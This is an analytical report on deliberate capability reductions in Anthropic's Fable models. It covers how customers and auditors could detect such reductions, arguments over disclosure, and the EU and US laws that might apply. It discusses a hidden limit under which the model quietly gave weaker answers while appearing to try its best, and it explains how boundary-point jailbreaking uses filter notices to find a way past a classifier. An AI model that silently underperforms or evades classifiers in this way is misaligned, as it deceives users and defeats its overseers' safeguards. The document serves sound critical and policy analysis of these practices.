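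Tied prompts are specific to one model, so the tester may have to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses the same set of prompts for every endpoint, both before and after a change.

None of these methods shows why a service changed, because new weights, a hidden instruction and a different type of chip can all change the answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues. So a company can sincerely promise that it doesn't alter a model's skills during serving, and its customers can still get worse answers than the model is capable of.

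### Proving which weights ran

A cooperative developer could offer much stronger evidence than the model's outputs. The simplest step is to publish a hash of the weights, a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different string. Calculating a hash takes very little computation compared with training a model, and publishing it reveals nothing useful about the weights. But a hash alone doesn't help a customer, who can't see which file the server loaded.

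Hardware attestation can supply that link. Some recent chips can run a program in a protected area, a trusted execution environment, that the operator of the server can't secretly alter. A customer could use it as follows:

1. The hardware measures the software and the weights as the server loads them.
2. It signs the measurements with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the measurements with the published hashes.

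The customer then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the company running the server. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2025 with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. The server produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests running at once, and about 15% fewer with one request at a time. The delay before the first token rose by 9% to 16% across the two conditions. The slowdown could be quite different for a leading model, which probably runs on many chips. The larger obstacle is that developers have to adopt the system, and outsiders have to be able to inspect the serving software whose hash they are checking.

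A provider can use a cryptographic proof of inference to show that a particular answer came from weights with a particular hash, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip maker. Generating these proofs is still far too slow for ordinary use, judging by figures that Chauvin and colleagues gave in 2025. They cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. They also cite TOPLOC, which compares compact records of the model's computation and needs much less computation itself, but it too works only if the provider takes part.

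Suppose Anthropic attested to the hash of Fable 5.2's weights with every answer. The engineer with the slow kernel would then know that the released weights had produced the answer. If the attestation also covered the rest of the serving software, it could rule out a hidden prompt, steering or add-on weights. It would not reveal the limit on the kernel skill, because Anthropic had trained that limit into the weights before calculating the hash. Tests of this kind only establish which weights ran, so a reduced model passes them all if the company serves it faithfully.

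A hash would still be useful to an auditor, who could examine a set of weights and publish the results with the weights' hash. Attestation could then assure customers that they were using the same weights. Without that check, a company could show the auditor one model and sell another.

### Promises about the whole system

Until customers can verify what a server runs, they depend mostly on what the developer promises. Forethought argues that developers have been making promises about the model when they should be making them about the product. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, commits the model to helping as well as it can or making clear where it isn't doing so. The June limit would have made the product help less well without saying so, with no change to the constitution. A classifier could just as easily make an honest model less honest about a sensitive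 question, or make an impartial one favour a particular company or government.

Forethought also worries that once a company has built the tools for such interventions, governments could press it to alter its model's answers. Governments have similarly pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who found a breach could then reasonably report it, as they could if the company violated its published rules for the model. Companies would have to describe any remaining conditional interventions prominently, not in an obscure section of a model card. They could also apply their rules for model behaviour to every deployment, or write a "system spec" that covers the model and the software around it.

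Forethought concedes that its pledge would give "rather weak" protection, and it wants third-party verification to follow. The pledge would still make hidden limits riskier for a company, because any engineer who builds or maintains them could report them. Anthropic's promise about Fable 5.2 is a step toward such a pledge, but it covers only one group of skills. Neither commitment would restrict built-in reductions.

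### What auditors would need, and what they have had

The claim that coding, hardware and traditional AI research are unaffected is the hardest for an outsider to check. A cleaner test than comparing saved versions of the model from before and after the reduction would be to repeat the training from the same earlier version without the limiting steps, then compare the two final models. An auditor could attribute differences between them to those steps, apart from random variation between training runs. With a simple before-and-after comparison, any other training Anthropic did in the same period might have improved coding and hidden a loss.

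As with customers' tests, the result would only put a limit on any loss. If both versions solve about 70% of coding tasks, narrowing the 95% margin of error on the difference to two points takes

n = 0.42 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,034

tasks for each version. Covering all three fields would take about 12,100 tasks per version. That is a lot for a customer but probably manageable for a company that trains leading models.

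If Anthropic had only left out training exercises, its training records would show which ones and perhaps why. An auditor could test whether the records were genuine by rerunning a short stretch of training from one saved version of the model and checking that the result is close to the next saved version.

METR and the UK AI Security Institute are not known to have had this level of access. METR ran its own tasks on the early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, which requires only outside access, and otherwise relied on what Anthropic told it. It compared the snapshot with Fable 5.1, so the result can't separate the effect of the reduction from the effects of other changes between the two releases.

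According to Mowshowitz, the system card for the 5.2 models also has a section on testing by the UK institute. It appears in the alignment chapter, which suggests that the institute was studying the model's behavior rather than its skill at writing kernels. The auditors in the institute's sandbagging game had deeper access, but only to models prepared for the game.

Verifying the Fable 5.2 claim would require a version of the model without the limiting steps, or records of what those steps were. Neither METR's comparison nor an alignment test would verify it.

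Anthropic has let outsiders assess sensitive matters before. Mowshowitz notes that METR had just estimated that AI speeds up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. METR presumably needed internal information for that. Comparing a few skills before and after a reduction would expose some details of training, but in principle it seems no more intrusive than METR's assessment.

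### Pooling tests of a fixed version

A built-in reduction stays the same as long as the developer keeps serving the same weights, so customers can combine many small tests into a large one. If 100 users each ran 14 different kernel tasks on both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, they would have 1,400 results per model, enough to detect a difference of about five points. No single user would have to spend tens of thousands of dollars.

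Testers checking a developer's statement would have to agree on the tasks, the effort setting and the exact version of each model, and record any fallbacks. They should also register each attempt before running it, so that bad results aren't overrepresented.

The same approach can fail for a serving-time limit. Fable 5 kept its name when Anthropic replaced the hidden limit in June, so tests from 10 June and 20 June would have measured two different products. If a hidden limit lowered success on a task from 70% to 50% for half of the testing period, the pooled result would be about 60%, which wouldn't describe the service at any time.

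Change detection can help keep such results apart. Each user could send a few standard prompts along with the kernel tasks, and the group could start a new pool of results whenever the answers to those prompts shifted. Some of the standard prompts should be about kernels, since a limit that depends on the topic wouldn't affect answers about unrelated topics such as colours.

Two users can also compare their access by sending the same kernel prompts to Fable 5.2 with the same settings on the same day, then applying model equality testing to their two sets of answers. A clear difference would suggest that the company was treating their accounts differently, or that their requests had reached servers set up in different ways. The comparison would not reveal a hidden limit that had applied equally to everyone from the first day.

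## What should a developer tell users?

Customers can check only part of what a developer says about a built-in reduction, and for the rest they depend on what the developer chooses to tell them. The most intense argument about disclosure was in June 2026, over the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. That limit acted while the model answered requests, so some arguments about it don't apply to a reduction in the weights.

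### Reasons to tell users

Some critics objected to the deception itself. Willison wrote that he was "not at all keen on a model that silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Interconnects called the hidden limit the damaging part of the model's safety story. Others objected because of what people do with the answers.

Jonathon Ready, who had noticed the paragraph in the system card, called the hidden policy a supply chain risk for people who rely on Claude. He runs a small travel company and trained two of its models himself, including one that puts search results in a better order. Although he wasn't building a frontier model, techniques that only AI laboratories used five years ago are now routine at start-ups, and Anthropic's examples of restricted work didn't make clear what else was restricted. If Claude gave him bad advice about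 his own model, he couldn't tell whether it was confused, his problem had no solution, or the policy had taken effect.

Testing is much better at catching wrong answers than answers that are worse than they could have been. A slow kernel can pass every test, and the engineer will keep looking for a faster one only if they have some reason to think it exists. This weakens the reply that a sensible company will test a language model's work anyway, since models often fail for reasons nobody explains.

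Users' reliance on a model is a weaker argument against a built-in reduction than against a hidden classifier, because a model with a built-in reduction performs consistently. A team that spends a month writing kernels with Fable 5.2 learns how well it writes them and can expect about the same next month. With a hidden classifier, the team's results might get worse because somebody described the project differently.

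Kotlikov (2026), in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, complained of "Premium rates for degraded output." This complaint is weaker from a customer who broke Anthropic's ban on building competing models. But classifiers make mistakes, and a customer whose harmless request was flagged paid the same price without breaking any rule. The ban is also very broad. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which count training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" as competition. Read literally, that would cover Ready's search tool.

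The contract can't justify keeping quiet about a built-in reduction, which affects every customer who needs the skill, whether or not they compete with Anthropic. But those customers may still get what they paid for. If the developer measures its published scores on the same weights it sells, the scores already reflect the reduction. Customers can then fairly complain that they overpaid only if the advertising led them to expect more. On its launch page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic says the model "sets a new bar in coding" and prices it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An engineer who bought it for kernel work based on that phrase alone would probably expect it to do better than Opus 5.5.

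To know when to try another tool, users also need to know the area of the reduction, but not the developer's reasons or methods. One commenter on the LessWrong post was checking some doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper when the visible version of the limit switched the work to Opus 4.8. The commenter wouldn't have known without the notice, because the work was still good, so having the choice to use another tool didn't matter much in that case.

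A developer that discloses a limit without saying clearly where it applies can put off far more users than the limit restricts. The post's author asked friends in AI safety research whether their work would trigger the hidden limit. Almost none of them could tell, and they became very hesitant to use Fable 5. Anthropic estimated that the limit would mainly affect fewer than one organisation in 1,000. If 50 in every 1,000 organisations work close enough to the boundary to worry, at least 49 of them are worrying about a limit that will hardly ever affect them.

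Hidden limits can also distort research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, discusses independent tests in which Fable 5 had a composite pass rate of 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. It argues that testing without the safeguards measures a model the public can't use, while testing with them measures "a moving target", because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Researchers can partly account for visible safeguards by reporting the date and the number of fallbacks, but they can't do this for hidden ones.

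A built-in reduction stays constant, but it is harder to notice because the low score looks natural. Suppose Anthropic decides to hold back its models' kernel skills, and an economist plots those skills for each company's best model over several years. Anthropic's line flattens in November 2026, and the economist wrongly concludes that progress is slowing. A government using the chart to judge how soon AI could speed up AI development would be misled about one of the skills that matter most. This argument for disclosure is stronger for built-in reductions than for serving-time limits, and it supports a public statement because most people who read the research aren't customers.

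The LessWrong post adds a reason for disclosure that should appeal to developers. When Anthropic's earlier filters blocked harmless requests, users complained, and the complaints helped the company make the filters more precise. If a limit is hidden, users can't see its mistakes to report them, so it could stay inaccurate or gradually expand. A similar problem arises when a reduction built into a model also weakens capabilities it wasn't meant to affect. Users can report that specific problem if they know what the reduction was meant to cover. Otherwise, they can report only that the model seems worse.

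### Reasons to say less

In the original system card, Anthropic gave reasons for limiting AI development work but none for hiding the limit. When it reversed the policy, it warned that the visible version might catch more harmless requests, which suggests that it had accepted secrecy partly to get fewer false positives.

Anthropic also gave a national security reason at that point. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that makes the best use of them. Anthropic didn't want Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimizing adversaries' chips. This, too, is a reason to restrict the work, but it doesn't explain why users shouldn't know about the restriction.

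The LessWrong post gives the best argument for secrecy, though its author presents it as a guess. Attackers can use a visible notice to learn whether each attempt got past the filter. The UK AI Security Institute had recently used this kind of feedback in a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly adjusts a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. The method found prompts that worked generally against Anthropic's classifiers.

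A simple example shows how much the notice helps. Suppose an attacker has 1,024 wordings of a request, ordered from obviously forbidden to obviously harmless, and the filter stops firing somewhere along the list. By testing the middle wording and repeatedly halving the list, the attacker can find that point in

log₂ 1,024 = 10

requests. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers. If the model fails 60% of the time with the limit and 40% without it, telling the two apart takes about

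7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.2² ≈ 94

graded attempts at each wording, or about 940 in all. Grading them may also be difficult, because a weakened answer can look perfectly reasonable.

The post describes a problem with this argument. If secrecy protects a limit so well, it is unclear why Anthropic showed notices for cybersecurity and biology, where evasion seems more dangerous. One possible reason is that a quietly weakened reply can be dangerous too. For example, if a hospital's security team asks Claude to look for flaws and is told there are none, it may leave its network open to attack.

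Commenters on the post disagreed about whom the secrecy would fool. One argued that a state such as China would work out the pattern within hours, so the secrecy would deceive only ordinary people. Another doubted this, because someone who had never seen the model's full ability at AI research might not recognise a weakened version. That doubt is reasonable, since even professional testers struggle to recognise one without a comparison model. But a large laboratory, unlike a company such as Ready's, can afford to compare Claude with several rivals on thousands of tasks.

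The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure would help users probe for the trigger, but developers can't use it for a reduction built into the weights, which has no trigger. Unusual prompts may bring back part of a suppressed skill, but usually much less than further training does.

Developers might still worry about publishing exactly which tasks a reduction affects. Someone who knew that Fable 5.2 was weak at kernels but good at hardware and ordinary programming could break a kernel into smaller problems and ask about each one separately. But a rival could also find the limits of the reduction with a graded series of test tasks for about $90,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Secrecy would therefore mostly keep the information from everyone else.

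Publishing details of what a biology reduction covers would be much riskier. A developer that listed the dangerous topics its data filter had missed would tell attackers what to ask about. Fewer honest customers would need such a list than would need to know about kernels. Developers should therefore decide how much detail to publish based on what someone could do with it.

Slowing down rivals is an uglier argument for silence, and not a convincing one. A rival that doesn't know Claude is weak at kernels will waste time on slow ones. Once Anthropic announces the weakness, the rival can switch to another company's model. But a serious competitor would compare models anyway, and silence would also waste the time of every other customer who writes kernels. Anthropic named kernels in November, so it evidently thought the reduction was worth making even if users knew about it.

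Users began accusing Claude of sabotage two weeks after the November announcement, but this doesn't show that the announcement only brought more trouble, because much of their suspicion went back to the limit that Anthropic had hidden. At the end of November, Levytam (2026) reported in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that the company was still explaining that it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June.

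A developer may also say little because it doesn't know exactly which capabilities the reduction affected. The effects of training spread in ways that nobody fully predicts, so the developer has good reason not to claim a sharp boundary. It can still publish what it tried to reduce and what it tested, and say that it hasn't tested the rest.

No developer can list every skill it chose not to teach. A model may be bad at thousands of things, from repairing clocks to writing in a rare dialect, because nobody thought they were worth the training time. A duty to disclose them all would produce a useless document. The list becomes manageable if it covers only skills that the developer deliberately held back and that would affect a buyer's choice. Kernel optimization in an expensive coding model clearly belongs on it.

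### Leaving out, training against and degrading on request

The engineer may get the same slow kernel because Anthropic left practice at the skill out of training, trained the model against using the skill, or weakened that particular answer. Anthropic's duties differ somewhat in these three cases.

Nobody is entitled to a model that is good at kernel work, so a developer that leaves out that training mainly has to avoid misleading buyers. One sentence can be enough. For example, Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 was not specifically trained for cyber tasks gives a security team reason to test the model before relying on it. The team doesn't need to know whether Anthropic acted out of caution or to save money, because the effect on its work is the same. An economist charting AI capabilities does need to know, because a model's weakness at a skill the company deliberately held back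 is little evidence of how hard that skill is to teach.

Training against a skill can damage other skills, so the developer should test related ones and report the results. It should also know whether it has removed the skill or only suppressed it, because a customer who fine-tunes the model on ordinary data might accidentally bring a suppressed skill back. If the skill is dangerous, though, telling the public that it is still in the weights could encourage people to recover it, so it may be better to tell auditors instead.

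Degrading answers to selected requests is the hardest practice to defend, since the developer's software picks out certain people's work and makes it worse. A general warning isn't enough, because a user who had read all of Anthropic's published June policy still couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer. When a reduction is built into the model, a clear description of the reduced area can replace a notice on each answer. If Anthropic says that the area includes kernels for AI chips, an engineer who asks for one already knows that the reduction applies. If the description is vague, the engineer will have nearly as much trouble telling whether an answer is affected as a Fable 5 user had in June.

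What a developer should tell users depends less on the technical method than on whether the limit varies by request. A developer that permanently merges add-on weights into the model only needs to describe the affected area clearly, but one that switches on the same weights for selected customers needs to notify those customers with every affected answer.

### The rule in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that it must not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its full effort. Claude may decline a task without giving its reasons, but it must be open about declining. The January 2026 version also says that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even when the company whose product they are using has restricted Claude, so they can look for help elsewhere.

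The first version of the June limit clearly broke this rule if the rule covers the whole product. Whether the model itself broke it is less clear, because Anthropic listed several methods of limiting the model. A hidden prompt telling Claude to be less helpful would have asked it to do what the constitution forbids. Steering or add-on weights would have reduced Claude's abilities, so it might still have been doing its best. The LessWrong post points out that users can't see this difference. To them, a model that quietly underperforms on its developer's behalf looks much like one that does so for its own reasons. The author doesn't accuse Anthropic of hostility to humanity, but thinks it set a dangerous precedent.

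A built-in reduction is compatible with the rule if the model lacks the skill, because a poor kernel is then an honest attempt. But if training has taught the model to write worse kernels than it could, each one would be a weakened answer presented as full effort, and the model might have no way of knowing that. A developer who accepts the rule therefore has a reason to leave a skill untaught instead of training a model to hide it.

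Section 7.6 of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports two possible welfare concerns about the June limit, without settling whether the model has experiences that matter. Early prototypes of the limit made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning and led to apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress using outward signs and probes of the model's activations, and found no increase in the launched version compared with the model without the limit.

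The other concern was that the limit might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised "various concerns", and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback that replaced the hidden limit, but still had some concerns about it. Anthropic doesn't expect to resolve these completely, but says it is working towards a version that Mythos 5 finds acceptable.

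The card doesn't list the concerns, so readers can't tell whether they were about deceiving users, being altered or something else. The LessWrong post includes a conversation in which Fable 5 called silent degradation "considerably more uncomfortable than refusal". Fable 5 also said a narrow, publicly announced version was defensible, but called for independent audits and firm limits on its scope. The post warns that Claude had searched the web and probably picked up opinions from articles about the dispute. According to the card, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

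The reasoning failures matter whatever one thinks about welfare, because they show that an intervention meant to lower one skill can interfere with a model's thinking in other ways. Anthropic caught the problem in its prototypes, which is a good reason to test more than the target skill before release.

### A graded disclosure

Most of the disagreement about disclosure is about how much detail to give. A developer can tell users that a reduction exists, what it covers and which model is a fair comparison without revealing how to undo it. Users also need to know roughly how large the reduction is, which areas the developer has tested, any known effects on other capabilities and what has changed between versions. They need somewhere to report suspected problems. Vetted users may need a version with the skill intact, while training records and sensitive details about the reduction's limits can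 go to auditors alone.

The developer can give less detail about reductions in more dangerous capabilities. For kernels, it could publish nearly everything except the training recipe. For a biology reduction, it might name the broad area, give the size as a range and show the exact boundaries only to auditors. But it should always disclose that the reduction exists, because otherwise people won't know to ask about the details.

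The table applies these lines to the statement on the launch page for Fable 5.2.

| Line | What the statement supplied | What it omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Anthropic limited some research skills during training | Nothing |
| Area | Kernel optimization and language-model architecture | Whether the list is complete |
| Comparison model | Opus 5.5, which customers can buy | Any version without the reduction |
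| Measured size | None; only that skill is "at about the level" of Opus 5.5 | The amount lost, the scores and the margin of error |
| Areas tested and found unaffected | Coding, hardware and traditional AI research | The tests and their results |
| Known spillover | An assurance that those areas were unaffected | Results for borderline work, such as kernels for image classifiers |
| Version history | A promise about changes while serving the model | A dated record of reductions in each version |
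| Route to report problems | None | A contact, and what happens to reports |
| Access for vetted users | None for the reduced skills | Whether Anthropic considered it |
| Details for auditors | None | Who has seen the training records or an unreduced version, if anyone |

The easiest omission to fix is in the second line. Anthropic could replace the word "including" with a complete list, or add a sentence saying that there are other areas it won't name. Either change would take up almost no space.

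The results for unaffected areas should also be easy to supply. Anthropic wrote that it had "ensured" the changes didn't affect them, so it presumably ran some tests. A programmer deciding whether to trust the model would want to know the margin of error, which could be seven points or two depending on the number of tasks.

The size of the reduction may be harder to report, because Anthropic may never have trained a version with the full skill. Training one would cost money and create the model it had decided not to build. Anthropic should then say that it hasn't measured the size. If it has the figure, it may not want rivals to know how much better an unreduced model would be, but a range such as 5 to 15 points would still help users and researchers.

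Giving vetted users the full kernel skill would require different weights. Anthropic lets organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, but a safety researcher admitted to either would get only looser filters, with the same reduced kernel skill. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold the full skill from everyone outside the company. If so, it could say in one sentence that the full skill isn't available, which would save researchers the trouble of applying.

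A version history would help even if nobody complained. Researchers comparing models released over several years would need to know whether Anthropic had deepened the reduction or removed it, and it could do either in the next model. The company already keeps a changelog for the Fable 5 system card, so it would only have to add a line for each version. A reporting address would help with spillover, because users could send their evidence directly to Anthropic. In November, they posted it on X first.

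A fuller statement needn't be long. With invented figures, it might read:

*We held back this model's skill at optimizing kernels for AI chips and designing language-model architectures, and no other skill. On 1,400 private kernel tasks, it solved 61%, against 60% for Opus 5.5 and 72% for a version trained without the limit. That is a loss of 11 points, give or take 3.5. We found no loss larger than two points in coding, hardware or traditional AI research. Kernels for image classifiers got about four points worse, which we did not intend. Fable 5.1 had no such reduction. An outside auditor has tested both versions. Please report unexpected weaknesses to the address below.*

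## What does the law already require developers to disclose?

None of the main EU and US laws on AI or consumer protection mentions deliberate capability reductions, but several could apply to them, depending on who bought the model and what the developer said about it. The table gives a rough interpretation of how far each law applies. Most of these interpretations are untested, because no court or regulator is known to have decided a case about a weakened AI model.

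| Law | Does it reach a built-in reduction? | Does it reach a hidden serving-time limit? | Who gets the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (duties for general-purpose models) | Probably, if it matters to firms building on the model | Probably | Those firms, and authorities on request |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (advertising and sales) | If knowing about it would change a consumer's decision | Same test, easier to meet | Consumers |
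| EU Digital Content Directive (faulty digital products) | If the model falls below what consumers can reasonably expect | Yes on the same test, and more strictly if added later | Consumers |
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act (unfair or deceptive business practices) | If the marketing misleads without it | Same test, easier to meet | Buyers |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (frontier AI) | Mainly if it is a safeguard against catastrophe | Mainly on the same condition | The public |
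| Illinois's SB 315 (frontier AI) | Same condition | Same condition | The public and an independent auditor |

### Firms that build on a model

The EU's AI Act comes closest to explicitly requiring developers to disclose capability reductions. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 53(1)(b), these providers must give firms that plan to build a model into their own AI systems enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model (European Commission, *Article 53*, current text).

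The duty in Article 53 applies whatever the reason for a limitation. A firm that uses Fable 5.2 in a tool for speeding up AI training can't understand the model well without knowing how well it writes kernels, so Article 53 probably covers a built-in reduction in that skill. But Anthropic could comply by telling the firm how well the model writes kernels, without saying that it had limited the skill on purpose.

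The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation and has no entry for deliberate capability reductions. The nearest entries are the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, the acceptable use policies, and the methods for curating training data. A developer that filtered out biology documents could mention this under data curation, but one that used unlearning would have no obvious place to report it. Article 53 also lets providers protect trade secrets, which could keep the training recipe out of the documentation.

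Article 53 covers the model, so it may not cover a hidden limit applied at serving time through a prompt, which is part of the software around the model. Anthropic might have argued in June that its limit on Fable 5 fell outside the duty for this reason. The argument would be weaker for steering and add-on weights, which change the model's own computation. Accepting the argument would also leave the firms with documentation for a product they couldn't buy.

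Authorities can get more information than these firms can. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and providers must explain their key design choices to it on request, including the reasons for them. Holding back a skill looks like a key design choice, so the AI Office could ask Anthropic whether it left cyber exercises out of Claude Opus 5's training as a precaution or for some other reason, which testing cannot establish.

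Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that both Anthropic and OpenAI signed. It comes with a Model Documentation Form, which the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced so that companies could record the required information in one place. The form specifies who each item is for, and individual users are not among the recipients. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they record. An engineer who uses Claude in Anthropic's own app therefore has no right to the documentation, and one who uses another company's tool depends on that company to pass it on.

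The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Firms that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office. Testing could be the most useful of these powers for measuring a capability reduction, though it is unclear whether the Commission could insist on seeing a version the provider never released.

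### When silence misleads a buyer

Consumer law can require disclosure even where no AI law does, if a company's silence would mislead its customers. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and the omission is likely to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Hiding the information or giving it too late also counts as an omission. The decision can be whether to buy a subscription or whether to keep one.

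The US test is similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, considers a company deceptive if what it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something material (Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that an omission deceived any particular person, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comments to the agency.

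Whether a reduction is material depends on the buyer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's capabilities "exceed those of every model we've previously made generally available" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez). A customer who wanted help with letters and tax forms would hardly have cared that the model was weaker at building pretraining pipelines, but a start-up that trained language models might have bought a different product.

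Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect fewer than one organisation in 1,000, so it would probably be immaterial to the average customer. But if a company aims its marketing at a particular group, both EU and US law allow a court or regulator to consider a typical member of that group instead. Anthropic markets its models heavily to programmers. It is less clear whether it also markets them to people who build frontier language models, since its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models.

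The wording of the advertising also matters. A general claim to be the strongest model can be true even if the model is weak in one area. American courts also often treat vague praise, such as "sets a new bar in coding", as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 effectively matched Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback was more specific, and riskier because the hidden limit applied in some of those sessions.

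That made the launch post close to a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Since its 1984 decision in *International Harvester*, the FTC has treated half-truths as deceptive more readily than complete silence. A developer that quietly left kernel practice out of training and made no claims about kernels would be closer to complete silence. The FTC could still call the practice unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

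The disclosure for Fable 5.2 is much harder to challenge because Anthropic named kernels and language-model architectures on the launch page. A complaint would have to concern an important area that the page left unnamed by using the word "including."

Even a strong case might not help the engineer with the slow kernel. EU consumer law protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so someone who uses Claude at work has to rely on the contract or on other rules. A separate EU directive protects businesses from misleading advertising, but it has no equivalent rule on omissions. Section 5 is broader, and the FTC has used it to protect small businesses.

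### Promised quality and later changes

The Digital Content Directive covers apps, online services and other digital products supplied to consumers. A product must match its contract and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect from products of the same type, taking the company's advertising into account. A model is therefore compared with similar products, not with an unreduced version of itself. If Fable 5.2 writes kernels about as well as its rivals, it probably meets the standard even if Anthropic reduced the model's skill by 20 points.

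If the model fell well short of the standard, the company would have to tell the customer specifically about the shortfall, not just state it on the launch page. The customer would then have to accept it expressly and separately, for example by ticking a box used only for that purpose.

Stricter rules apply when a company changes a service during a subscription. It needs a valid reason set out in the contract, has to tell customers clearly, and can't charge them for the change. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company generally has to warn customers in advance and let them leave without charge within 30 days. A company would very likely break these rules if it secretly switched on a limit mid-subscription or swapped in weaker weights under the same model name. Moving subscribers from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is a less obvious case, because Anthropic says it limited progress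 on kernels, so the skill may not have fallen at all.

The directive also requires the company to prove that its service met the standard if a fault becomes apparent while the service is being provided. A subscriber would still need some evidence of a fault, but wouldn't have to run thousands of kernel tasks to show what caused it.

### The FTC's proposal on steering

The FTC may extend section 5 to the way companies design their models. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) argued that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. The law firm Steptoe called this a significant new theory, because section 5 cases about AI had mostly concerned claims about products.

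Anthropic's hidden June limit fits the theory fairly well, because the company planned to make answers worse for a purpose users hadn't chosen and didn't mention this in the launch post. Disclosure can prevent deception under the proposal, but Arnold & Porter note that it would have to be prominent and lasting enough to change what customers expect. A disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough, and one paragraph in a 319-page system card probably wouldn't be much better.

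However, the proposal mainly targets political bias. In its press release, the FTC described the problem as companies distorting outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and slowing down rival AI developers isn't ideological in the usual sense. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, under the proposal, mistakes caused by real technical limits don't violate section 5 on their own, and preventing cyberattacks raises no concern. The attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills would therefore probably be acceptable. Reducing kernel skill doesn't obviously fall under either exception.

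How the developer made the reduction could matter here. If a model never learned to write fast kernels, its weakness resembles an ordinary technical limit, even though the developer chose it. A model trained to hide the skill looks more like one its developer has steered.

The statement won't have the force of a statute even if the FTC adopts it. The law firm BCLP says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw this one, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC's earlier cases are less open to legal challenge. DLA Piper (2026) counted three since April 2025 over deceptive AI marketing, including one against a company accused of misrepresenting what its "AI software" could do.

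### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When releasing one, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a summary of its assessment of those risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon.

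A reduction in a model's biology or hacking skills could be one of the safeguards in such a framework, and the developer would then have to describe it at least in general terms. A reduction in kernel optimization skills fits less easily because a faster kernel doesn't hurt anyone directly, though it could speed up AI research and so bring more dangerous models sooner. Neither the framework nor the risk summary has to mention a reduction unless it is part of how the developer manages a catastrophic risk.

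Anthropic's June limit might also have counted as a general restriction on use. If so, the system card probably satisfied SB 53, which requires publication on the developer's website but not a notice with each answer. The law treats deception by an AI model as a reportable incident only when the model deceives its own developer to get around controls and this raises the risk of catastrophe. That rule doesn't cover a developer that has its model mislead customers.

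SB 53 could be more useful against false claims of safety. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under this law, a company could be penalized for claiming to have removed a model's bioweapon skills when it knew it had only suppressed them, but probably not for exaggerating a reduction in kernel skill.

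New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Reducing a model's skill at kernels isn't a safety incident in the ordinary sense, so the Act probably adds little for users who want to know about such reductions.

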